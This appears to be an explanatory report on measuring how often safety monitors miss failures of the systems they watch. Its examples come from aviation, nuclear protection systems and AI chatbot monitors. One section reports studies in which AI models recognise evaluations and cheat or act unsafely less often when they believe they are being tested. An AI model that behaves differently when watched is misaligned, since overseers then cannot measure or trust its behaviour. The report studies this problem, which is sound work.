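| Plain | 800 | 20 | 40 | 1 | 1 | 95% |
| All | 1,000 | 80 | 140 | 31 | 11.2 | 61% |

Within each group, the chatbot and the monitor fail independently, so the disguise accounts for all of the correlation between their failures. Overall, the two still fail together, because the monitor's coverage is lowest where the chatbot fails most. The developer should therefore work on disguised requests first.

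The table also shows that coverage depends on the mix of demands. If 2% of harmful requests in use are disguised, instead of 20%, the same monitor has a coverage of 86%. To combine the groups, a tester has to weight each by its expected share of the failures in use, rather than its share of the demands.

To check for the other form of coupled failure, the tester would group the 80 harmful responses by severity and see whether coverage falls as severity rises, though each group would contain very few cases.

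### How many failures are enough

A monitor with coverage c has a cⁿ chance of catching all of n independent hazards. At 95% coverage, this chance is 5.1% for 58 hazards and 4.8% for 59, so a tester needs 59 hazards with no misses to say with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 95%. For 99% coverage, the tester needs 299.

A good monitor can easily fail this test. A monitor with a true coverage of 99% has only a 55% chance of catching all 59 hazards. The tester can allow for a miss or two, but must decide in advance how many misses to allow and collect more hazards.

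| Misses allowed | Hazards needed to support 95% coverage | Hazards needed to support 99% coverage | Chance that a monitor with 99% coverage passes the 95% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 87% |

These numbers apply to each group separately. Three levels of severity and four types of shift make 12 groups, which need at least 708 hazards in total. If the system fails on one demand in a thousand, that means testing at least 708,000 demands, and more if some groups are rare. Testing more groups also makes it more likely that at least one will pass by chance. If coverage were exactly 95% in all 12 groups, the chance that at least one would show no misses in 59 hazards would be 45%. To keep this chance below 5%, the tester would need 107 hazards in each group.

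The hazards also have to be independent. A monitor that misses one video frame of a dangerous incident will probably miss the next. If a test uses 60 such frames, five from each of 12 incidents, and the correlation within an incident is 0.5, the frames are worth about 20 independent hazards. Catching all 60 would support a coverage of only 86%.

With a small sample, testers can more easily show that a monitor is bad than that it is good. Monitor A in the first section caught two of ten severe hazards, so its coverage of them is probably below 51%. If it had caught all ten, the tester could have concluded only that its coverage was probably above 74%.

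### Causing failures on purpose

When real failures are too rare, testers can cause them, a method called fault injection. They might damage a computer's memory, plant bugs in a program or blur a camera's pictures, then measure what share of the resulting failures the monitor detects. Popov and Strigini discuss when this is a fair estimate of the share it would detect in use (its coverage), and contrast two cases.

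Cosmic radiation, which can corrupt the data in a computer, is the favourable case for testing. Testers can expose the computer to much stronger radiation than it will meet in use, so that faults that would take years to appear turn up quickly. If the stronger beam hits the same parts of the computer in the same proportions, with the same mix of radiation types, there is no reason to think that it changes the share of faults the monitor can detect. The test can still go wrong if the intense beam causes a second fault while the computer is dealing with the first. Testers can check for this by measuring how often faults occur and how long the computer takes to respond.

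The computer also has to run the same software on a similar mix of demands. The same fault can cause a detectable error in one program and an undetectable one in another.

Planted bugs can give a misleading estimate of how well a monitor catches real software bugs. Testers choose common types of bug and insert them one at a time, so each test version contains the program's real bugs and one planted bug. But the chance that the monitor misses a planted bug may be unrelated to the chance that it misses a real one. Suppose a checker raises an alarm only when a computed sine is too large. If 80 of 100 planted bugs make the answer too large and the rest make it too small, the checker's measured coverage is about 80%. But if the program's only real bug makes every answer slightly too small, the checker's actual coverage is zero.

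Popov and Strigini object to ranking competing products by their fault-injection estimates, which some engineers do even though they accept that the figures are unreliable. The objection is that the error can differ between products, so the best one might do worst in the test. They see fault injection as useful for debugging a monitor and as a minimum standard, for example to reject any product that can't cope with a basic set of faults. They call for researchers to compare its estimates with records from real use, and to publish the results, to find out when the estimates can be trusted as predictions.

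Testing a monitor with blurred pictures or artificially disguised requests is more like testing with planted bugs than with radiation, because nobody knows how common each kind of damage or disguise will be in use. If the monitor misses many of them, it has a real weakness, but catching them all shows only that it can handle those particular kinds.

To keep their model simple, Popov and Strigini assume that the injected fault does not affect the monitor. An experiment built on the same assumption cannot find a hazard that disables the monitor. The simulated car test had this gap because it corrupted only the controller's laser readings, and the aircraft landing test had it because it left the flight data unchanged. To look for a common cause, the tester has to inject the fault into something that the system and the monitor share, such as the power supply, a sensor or the text that both of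 them read. For a smoke alarm, this means cutting the mains power and then introducing smoke.

### What testers can learn without labels

Labels, the correct answers that people supply, are expensive, and new data usually come without them. Statisticians can estimate the error rates of several checkers from how often they agree, but the usual methods assume that the checkers err independently for any given correct answer. That assumption is false when a monitor and its system tend to fail together. If two checkers are wrong on the same 10% of yes-or-no claims, they agree every time, and these methods would estimate both error rates as zero.

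Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some false agreement without labels and without assuming independence. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", so that exactly one of the two is true. A checker that accepts both must be wrong about one, even if we don't know which. If two checkers each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. The consistency floor is the share of pairs on which this happens, and the rate of false agreement can't be lower than this floor.

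Suppose two checkers judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In six of those 10 pairs, both also accept the true claim. False agreement is 10%, and the consistency floor is 6%. In the other four pairs, at least one checker accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip. A flip contains no contradiction, so it can't be distinguished from a correct verdict without labels.

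The floor gives no useful upper limit. Suppose the two checkers are right about both claims in another 85 pairs. A tester without labels can't tell these from shared flips, so the tester can conclude only that false agreement is between 6% and 95%. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the verdicts alone can't give tighter limits.

After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer "Yes", the floor accounted for 30–78% of the false agreement between outputs and 5–77% of that between probes. Up to 37% of the claims that both models' outputs accepted were false, and the floor could show without labels that at least 11% were false.

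The floor is least informative for checkers that rarely contradict themselves. Probes trained on both claims in each pair often got both wrong, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one. If a developer trains two checkers to be consistent, the floor may fall towards zero while false agreement stays the same. A low floor therefore doesn't rule out a problem, although a high one proves that a problem exists.

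The researchers also trained a classifier to find errors that the floor can't detect, by picking out false claims from those that both models had accepted. On the kinds of data used in training, it had an AUROC of 0.82. A simpler score based on the probes' confidence, which needed no labels beyond those used to train them, reached 0.77. On new datasets, performance fell to between 0.64 and 0.66. Such a detector therefore works least well when a tester relies on it to find shared errors after a shift.

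### Watching a stream of data for shift

Even a careful measurement of coverage goes out of date when the data change. A sequential test watches new data as they arrive and signals when they no longer resemble the old data. Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, describe a test for robots that repeat a task, such as an aircraft that often taxis along a runway. It needs no labels and works like a series of bets:

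1. A small neural network learns to tell recent data from older data. If nothing has changed, it can do no better than a coin toss.
2. The test starts with a stake of 1. Each correct guess multiplies the stake by 1.46, and each wrong guess multiplies it by 0.54.
3. The test raises an alarm if the stake reaches 100.

After n guesses, of which S were correct, the stake is

M = e^S / ((1 + e)/2)ⁿ.

If the guesses are coin tosses, the two multipliers average 1, so the expected stake never changes. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale. By Doob's inequality, a martingale that starts at 1 and never becomes negative has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. The chance of a false alarm therefore stays at or below 1% however long the test runs. Ordinary statistical tests lose their guarantee if someone repeats them on each new piece of data until one gives an alarm.

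By the same formula, the stake can reach 100 after 13 guesses at the earliest, if all of them are correct. If the network is right 80% of the time, reaching 100 takes about 26 guesses. If it is right less than 62% of the time, the stake tends to shrink, so a subtle shift may never cause an alarm with these multipliers.

Hindy and colleagues tried the test in a flight simulator with an aircraft that steers by camera. Once the camera images began to degrade, the test took 14.92 iterations on average to raise an alarm, compared with 38.10 for an earlier martingale method.

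They also tested the system's inputs and outputs separately to find the cause of a shift. At a new airport, the pictures look different and the aircraft's deviations from the centreline change, so both tests should raise an alarm. The remedy is to collect new data and retrain. If the camera is wearing out, the pictures become grainier but the aircraft moves as before, so only the input test should raise an alarm, and the remedy is to replace the camera. With two tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is at most 2%.

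These second monitors can share the first one's weaknesses, depending on their input. A test on raw images uses its own network, so blind spots in the main system's features don't affect it. But Hindy and colleagues also apply the test to the system's intermediate features. If those features hardly change when cloud hides the ground, as happened with some of the satellite encoders, the test has little to detect.

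A test on outputs depends even more on the system. To diagnose a worn camera, the engineers must assume that the system still estimates its position correctly from grainy pictures. If the grain also causes wrong estimates, the outputs change too, and the engineers may retrain the system when they should replace the camera.

Reading different data doesn't solve the problem of timing. Hindy and colleagues designed their method for gradual shifts, not single rare events. A pedestrian who steps into the road once gives the test only one guess, and it needs at least 13. A test on inputs also can't detect a change in the right answers when the inputs stay the same. The shifts it does detect may be harmless, so its alarm is best used as a signal to measure the monitor's coverage again.

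### When the system recognises the test

Coverage measured in tests predicts coverage in use only if the system fails in the same ways in both. Some AI systems can detect when they are being tested, and may then behave differently. In one pre-release test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 that summarises AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

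A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave differently. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models acting as agents on long tasks in which they meet warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six behaved safely less often in OpenAI's tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured made a large one, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose.

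A small experiment found a stronger effect in a newer model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The blogger calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single task. It does not necessarily conflict with OpenAI's finding, because the added line revealed both that the task was a test and what the test measured.

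None of these studies measured a monitor's coverage, but a change of this size would make coverage harder to estimate. A tester who needs 59 cases of cheating has to run the task about 174 times if cheating occurs in 34% of runs, and about 843 times if it occurs in 7%.

The remaining cases may also be unrepresentative. Suppose that in 1,000 runs in real use, a model cheats obviously 300 times and subtly 40 times. A monitor that catches 90% of obvious cheating and 25% of subtle cheating has 82% coverage. Now suppose the model recognises a test and cheats only 70 times. If all 70 cases are obvious, measured coverage is 90%. If 30 are obvious and 40 are subtle, measured coverage is 53%. The test can make the monitor look better or worse than it is, and the tester can't tell which from the test results alone.

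One remedy is to estimate coverage from real use by having people review a random sample of the system's work, whether or not the monitor raised an alarm. This avoids artificial tests but takes a lot of labour when hazards are rare. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a hazard, reviewers would have to read about 590,000 conversations to find 59. A language model could do the reading instead, but if it misses the same hazards as the monitor, the review will overestimate the monitor's coverage.

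## Designs that keep monitor failures apart from system failures

A monitor and its system may share a sensor or a power supply that is expensive to replace by the time a test shows that they fail together. Designers can avoid some of this sharing from the start. They can give the monitor its own evidence, make it simple enough to contain no faults, treat a missing signal from it as a warning, or keep the system out of untested conditions.

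### Separate evidence

If a monitor shares a sensor with the system it checks, one fault in that sensor can cause the system to make an error and the monitor to miss it. A monitor with its own source of information avoids this common cause. The source might be a sensor that works on a different physical principle, such as radar if the system uses a camera, or a record that the system cannot alter.

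Two sensors of the same type give much weaker protection. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023), in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, point out that two working air-data sensors on one aircraft are unlikely to give radically different readings, because they sample much the same air. A second sensor therefore helps when the first breaks, but not when outside conditions disrupt both. On Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, ice crystals probably blocked the speed probes, which all worked in the same way.

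Using different equipment has helped in practice. The Airbus A320 has two types of flight-control computer, with different processors and different software. Each computer also has a control channel and a separately programmed monitoring channel, and the aircraft isolates the computer if the two channels disagree by more than a set amount for long enough. On one occasion in the 1.5 million hours the A320 had flown by December 1992, the air conditioning failed and both computers of one type shut down, because their batch contained a component that did not fully meet the temperature requirement. The other type took over. If all the computers had contained that component, the heat might have disabled them all.

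Planned separation can be lost during development. Ashmore and colleagues report that Boeing had separate teams write the software for an earlier aircraft project that led to the 777. The teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that they lost their independence. In the 777 itself, most of the variety comes from different processors and their compilers.

The path from the monitor to the person who has to act also needs to be separate from the monitored system. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain that the computer controlling the fuel transfer gave correct commands but could not transmit them. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's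 warning computer ignored that device's low-fuel alarm unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. The investigators recommended that the device always be able to trigger a warning.

The same principle applies to AI models that check other programs' actions. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that models approving payments tend to fail together when they read the same record. At equal safety, counting the separate records behind the approvals blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for counting votes.

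Using separate evidence adds expense and often reduces accuracy. The car that braked by radar alone worked in the dark but performed worst in its group in daylight. Welbourne writes in *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power* that two protection systems in a nuclear plant also need fire barriers between them, independent air conditioning and power, and earthquake testing before an assessor can treat them as independent.

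### How aircraft engineers look for common causes

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from 2024, counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Manufacturers therefore can't treat two devices as independent just because nobody has thought of a reason for them to fail together, which is an easy assumption to make. Since no single failure may cause a catastrophe, a monitor that might fail along with its system does not count as a second line of defence.

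Engineers search for hidden connections with three kinds of analysis, which the industry standard ARP4761 also covers:

- Zonal safety analysis goes through the aircraft one area at a time. Engineers ask how the equipment in each area could affect its neighbours, for example whether a leaking pipe could soak both a computer and the wiring of its monitor.
- Particular risk analysis starts with an event outside the systems, such as a fire, a burst tyre or a bird strike, and follows its effects through everything it could reach.
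- Common mode analysis takes failures that the safety calculation treats as independent and looks for errors that could cause them all, in the specification, software, manufacture or maintenance.

The FAA's list of common causes includes sensors that supply several systems, lost power and localised fires. It also includes protective devices that disconnect several components at once when they get too hot, so a safety device can itself be the common cause.

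Cargo fires show how this separation affects the arithmetic. The FAA accepts a probability of 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour for a fire in a cargo compartment, and allows catastrophic failures at a rate of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. If an undetected fire would destroy the aircraft, the detector can miss no more than about 3% of fires. Suppose the detector is out of order 0.1% of the time. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹, well below the limit. But if one fire in ten burns through the detector's wiring before the alarm sounds, the probability of an undetected fire is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which is over the limit by more than the factor of three that the FAA allows as a margin.

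These analyses find only the causes that somebody thinks of. In 2020, all three primary flight-control computers of an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it landed in Taipei, disabling the automatic brakes, the thrust reversers and the wing panels that help slow the aircraft. The crew braked manually and stopped the aircraft about 30 feet before the end of the runway. Ashmore and colleagues note that the same software had been used on more than 8.7 million flights with no similar failure reported.

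### A monitor simple enough to be perfect

Separate evidence should reduce the covariance between the system's failures and the monitor's misses, but engineers can rarely say by how much. Littlewood and Rushby describe a case in which engineers don't need to know this, but it requires a monitor so simple that it might contain no faults.

They consider two devices, called channels, either of which can bring a plant to a safe state alone. Channel A is complex, and everyone expects it to fail occasionally. Channel B is simple enough that it may be perfect, meaning that it would never fail on any demand, however long it ran. Let pA be the chance that A fails on a random demand, and pB the chance that B is imperfect. The argument has five steps:

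1. Protection fails only if both channels fail on the same demand.
2. A perfect B never fails, so protection can fail only if B is imperfect.
3. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails whenever A does. The chance of joint failure is then at most the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
4. B's imperfection is a fixed property that does not vary between demands. For someone who already knows pA, learning that B has a fault somewhere gives no information about whether A will fail on the next demand.
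5. Multiplying the two probabilities is therefore correct:

P(both fail) ≤ pA × pB.

In the covariance formula, the monitor's miss rate m(x) varies from one demand to the next. Here the constant pB replaces m(x), so the covariance is zero.

Suppose channel A fails on one demand in 1,000, and that if a team built channel B from scratch many times, one version in 100 would contain a fault. Which version is used does not affect which demand comes next, so the chance that B is faulty and A fails on a given demand is 1/100 × 1/1,000, or one in 100,000. Multiplying would be unsafe for an ordinary second channel that fails on one demand in 100, because it might fail on the same demands as A.

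The bound is an average over all the versions of B that the team might have built, but a real plant has only one. If that one is faulty, the two channels could fail together on one demand in 1,000, a hundred times the calculated figure.

### What the bound leaves out

Assessors do not know pA and pB exactly, and their doubts about the two may be connected. Suppose they think it equally likely that the developers understood the requirements well (pA = 0.0001, pB = 0.001) or badly (pA = 0.0019, pB = 0.019). The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, so multiplying them gives 0.00001. But the average of the products is 0.000018, nearly twice as high, because the assessors' beliefs about pA and pB covary.

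Littlewood and Rushby put such shared doubts into a separate number, C, the probability of a fault common to both channels. They assume that such a fault would make protection certain to fail, so the bound becomes

P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB,

where PA and PB are the assessors' average estimates for the two channels when there is no such fault. With C = 10⁻⁵, PA = 10⁻³ and PB = 10⁻², the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, half of it from C. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ would reduce their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would stay at about 10⁻⁵. Beyond that point, only better evidence about common causes would help.

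Testing can provide the estimate for A. About 30,000 realistic tests without a failure support a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence. The evidence for B is mostly analysis, such as a computer-checked proof that the program meets its specification. If B fails even once in testing, the claim that it is perfect is refuted, and the developers have to replace the whole channel. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of PB between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but concede that nobody had experience assessing such probabilities.

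A monitor also needs a separate claim about false alarms. Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 hours, and its monitor has a one in 1,000 chance of having a fault that makes it miss failures. Excluding common-cause failures, undetected failures then occur at most once in 10 million hours on average. If the monitor also has a one in 1,000 chance of having a fault that causes a false alarm every 1,000 hours, false alarms occur once in a million hours on average, which is ten times the maximum rate of undetected failures.

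The Space Shuttle's backup software was designed to be simple. A report by Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) describes a program of only 12,000 words of instructions, about half of them for flight control, which its developers tested exhaustively. Different companies wrote the main and backup programs, and the backup's programmers could not reuse any of the main program's code. But both programs used the same programming language and ran on the same model of computer, so those common causes of failure remained.

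A perfect monitor would also keep training from weakening it, since it would miss no failures. However, engineers can claim that a monitor is perfect only if they can exactly define the property it checks. A program that checks whether a number exceeds a limit, or whether each step of a proof follows the rules, could plausibly be perfect. Nobody has defined harmful requests exactly enough for a simple program to recognise every one.

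### The two protection systems at Sizewell B

The difficulty of assessing Sizewell B, a nuclear reactor on England's east coast, prompted this work. Welbourne explains why such a plant needs two protection systems. Some faults, such as a loss of the water that feeds the boilers, can happen up to ten times a year, while regulators typically want less than one release of radioactive material in a million years. Protection against the most frequent faults must therefore fail less than once in 10 million demands. No one can claim that a single system fails less often than about once in 10,000 to 100,000 demands, however many identical parts it has, because common causes such as human error can affect all the parts.

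Sizewell B's primary protection system runs about 100,000 lines of code. It can test its own hardware and keep working when parts of it fail. It was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary system does much less and uses hard-wired circuits instead of software. Either system can shut the reactor down. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the secondary system was simple enough that its designers could have claimed it might be free of design faults.

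In a written answer to Parliament, a minister said that the primary system would protect against all faults, but the secondary only against the "less unlikely" ones (Hansard, 1989). The bound for two channels therefore does not apply to the rarest faults, though relying on the primary system alone can still be acceptable. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 years and the primary system fails on one demand in 1,000, protection fails once in 10 million years. But this holds only if the primary system works as well on rare faults as on common ones.

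The official assessments were also constrained by the limit that C represents. In *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system*, Daly and Orme (1992) found the protection acceptable, but common-mode failures, not random ones, limited the reliability they could claim for each system.

Other countries have accepted two computer systems. At the Darlington plant in Canada, the designers gave the two systems different software and different ways of shutting down the reactor, and reportedly claimed a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴ for each. The regulator later asked for much more evidence, including about 10,000 successful test shutdowns. By themselves, that many successes would show only that the failure probability is below about 3 × 10⁻⁴, at 95% confidence. Interest in hard-wired systems has continued, and ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, sees strong potential in a hard-wired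 system for the Rolls-Royce small modular reactor.

### Treating silence as danger

A smoke alarm is silent when there is no fire, but also when it has no power. Designers can remove this ambiguity by letting the system run only while the monitor gives positive evidence of safety. If the hazard disables the monitor, the evidence stops and the system stops too.

The simplest version is a heartbeat, a signal that the monitored device has to send at regular intervals. A separate timer raises an alarm if one is missing. *Pulsed Multichannel Protection System with Saturable Core Magnetic Logic Units* (1986), a patent for nuclear plants, builds the heartbeat into the wiring. Clock pulses pass through the protection logic and power the coils of the reactor's shutdown switches. If the pulses stop for any reason, the coils lose power, which has the same effect as a command to shut down.

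Heartbeats also shorten the time a broken monitor can go unnoticed. In an FAA example, a hidden failure occurs four times in a million hours and mechanics check for it every 1,000 hours. The chance that the part has failed by the time of a check is 0.4%, which is above the FAA's limit of 0.1% for a hidden failure that leaves an aircraft one fault away from catastrophe. Checking every 250 hours would meet the limit. A heartbeat every second would reduce the chance to about one in a billion. Periodic checks are also useless if the hazard itself breaks the monitor, since that can happen minutes after a successful check.

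But a heartbeat shows only that a device is running. Before the explosion that killed 15 people at the Texas City oil refinery in 2005, operators overfilled a tower until the liquid stood about 158 feet high, while the level transmitter, the instrument that reported the liquid's height, showed about 8 feet and falling. The transmitter could measure only the bottom few feet of the tower, and its readings no longer reflected the level once liquid had covered it. It was still sending readings, so a heartbeat would have continued. A range check, which rejects values that an instrument should never show, would have accepted 8 feet.

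A rule requiring positive evidence could have checked the reading against the amount of liquid in the tower. Pumps had been filling it for about three hours with almost nothing flowing out, so the level could not have been falling. A separate high-level alarm had also stayed silent after the transmitter's reading passed the level at which that alarm should have sounded. Under this rule, either contradiction would have stopped the pumps.

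The rule would have interrupted many start-ups, because operators at the refinery often filled the tower beyond the transmitter's range. Earlier start-ups had not ended in an explosion. If the rule had stopped most of them, the operators might have bypassed it, just as people disconnect smoke alarms that react to cooking. An instrument that covered the whole tower would have prevented most of these false alarms.

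An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, is too steep and the wings lose lift. On Air France flight 447, the aircraft's computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, and switched off the stall warning while the aircraft was still stalled. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the speed reading rose and the warning came back. The computers could instead have kept the warning on until valid readings showed that the stall had ended. This might not have saved the aircraft, because the crew had not recovered while the warning was sounding.

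That rule would also cause false alarms. Aircraft taxi below 60 knots, so the warning would sound every time unless another sensor confirmed that the wheels were on the ground. Sensor faults in normal flight would add more false alarms. According to one FAA figure, conditions that require a stall warning occur 2.5 times per million flight hours. If valid speed readings disappeared ten times per million hours in aircraft that were not stalling, four out of five stall warnings would be false. A pilot near the ground who lowered the nose in response to a false warning could crash. A separate message that the stall warning is unavailable would be safer, although it would not tell the crew that they were stalling.

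Stopping on implausible data can be dangerous too. In 1997, an Airbus A300 flying as American Airlines flight 903 went through a series of stalls and rolled at more than 40 degrees a second. Littlewood and Rushby explain that a monitor, working as specified, treated these readings as impossible and therefore as a sign that a data connection had failed. The connection reset automatically, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. Emergencies produce extreme readings, so a range check that removes information can couple monitor failures to system failures.

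Some systems cannot stop safely. On the first Ariane 5 rocket, the active guidance unit detected a number too large for it to store and shut down as designed. The backup, which ran the same software, had shut down moments earlier for the same reason, and the rocket was lost.

### Operating limits and re-testing

Designers can also keep the system out of conditions in which it and its monitor are likely to fail together. The FAA expects equipment to operate only in environments no harsher than those its makers have qualified it for. The position monitor in the aircraft landing tests used flight data to apply a similar limit.

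In the earlier example, the system fails on 10% of hard demands and the monitor misses half of those failures. In a million demands, 100,000 of them hard, 5,009 failures go undetected, 5,000 on hard demands and nine on the rest. If the system refuses every hard demand, only those nine remain, but it handles a tenth fewer demands.

Somebody usually has to handle the demands that the system refuses. If a person handles them and fails on 2%, there are 2,009 undetected failures instead of nine. That is still far fewer than 5,009, but handing over would make this system less safe if the person failed on more than 5%. A person who has to take over suddenly may do much worse than 2%. On Air France flight 447, the autopilot disconnected when the speed readings became inconsistent, and the aircraft stalled soon after the pilots took control.

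The limit also needs a monitor to recognise hard demands. If it recognises 90% of them, the person fails on 1,800, and the hard demands it misses lead to another 500 undetected failures. Recognition can fail, as it did for the position monitor, whose flight data could not show that fog or a dirty lens had spoiled the picture. A limit protects best when the dangerous condition is easy to measure, such as darkness, altitude or the length of a prompt.

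A limit based on old tests provides little information about a new version. In April 2001, all three main command computers on the International Space Station failed a few days after receiving new software. ORNL attributes one failure to an independent fault and the other two to a common cause, and engineers later found an error in the new software. The station's lower-level computers, which had a different function, kept basic life support running and triggered a restart.

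The FAA expects manufacturers to assess how every modification affects the existing safety analysis, although the result may be a short statement that the analysis still applies. A written assessment is not enough for a system that keeps learning, because its developers cannot tell from its weights which failures have changed. They need to run the system and the monitor together whenever either one changes.

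If updates were monthly, repeating the 708-hazard test from the earlier example with 12 groups after each one would take 8,496 hazards a year. Reusing hazards from earlier tests takes less work and can reveal that a monitor has stopped working, as activation probes did after some model updates. But old cases cannot include the new kinds of failure that training may have introduced, such as those the most trained controller in the driving simulation must have had.

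### Independence, accuracy and availability

The same system of easy and hard demands can show how these aims conflict. Suppose the system and its monitor use the same camera, which the system steers by. The monitor raises false alarms on 1% of the demands the system handles correctly. A second monitor, which uses radar, misses 20% of failures on easy and hard demands alike and raises false alarms on 3% of the demands handled correctly. The table assumes that the two monitors err independently within each kind of demand.

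| What stops the system | Undetected failures | Coverage | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera monitor | 5,009 | 54% | 9,891 |
| Radar monitor | 2,180 | 80% | 29,673 |
| Either monitor | 1,002 | 91% | 39,267 |
| Both monitors together | 6,187 | 43% | 297 |

The radar monitor lets through less than half as many failures as the camera monitor, because its misses do not increase where the system fails. Its miss rate averaged over all demands is higher, at 20% compared with 5.9%, so a buyer who compared only averages would choose the camera. The radar monitor could miss up to 46% of failures and still let fewer through than the camera monitor, but it stops the system unnecessarily three times as often.

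Letting either monitor stop the system gives the best protection and the most false alarms. If the two monitors shared a power supply that disabled both in 5% of the failures on hard demands, undetected failures would rise from 1,002 to 1,452. Adding more monitors on the same supply could never bring the total below 500.

Stopping on either alarm prevents 5,185 more undetected failures than requiring both, but it causes 38,970 more false alarms, or about 7.5 for each additional failure prevented. That is worthwhile if a false alarm means a brief stop and an undetected failure means a crash. If the two do equal harm, stopping on either alarm is worse than having no monitor, because the system fails only 10,900 times on its own.
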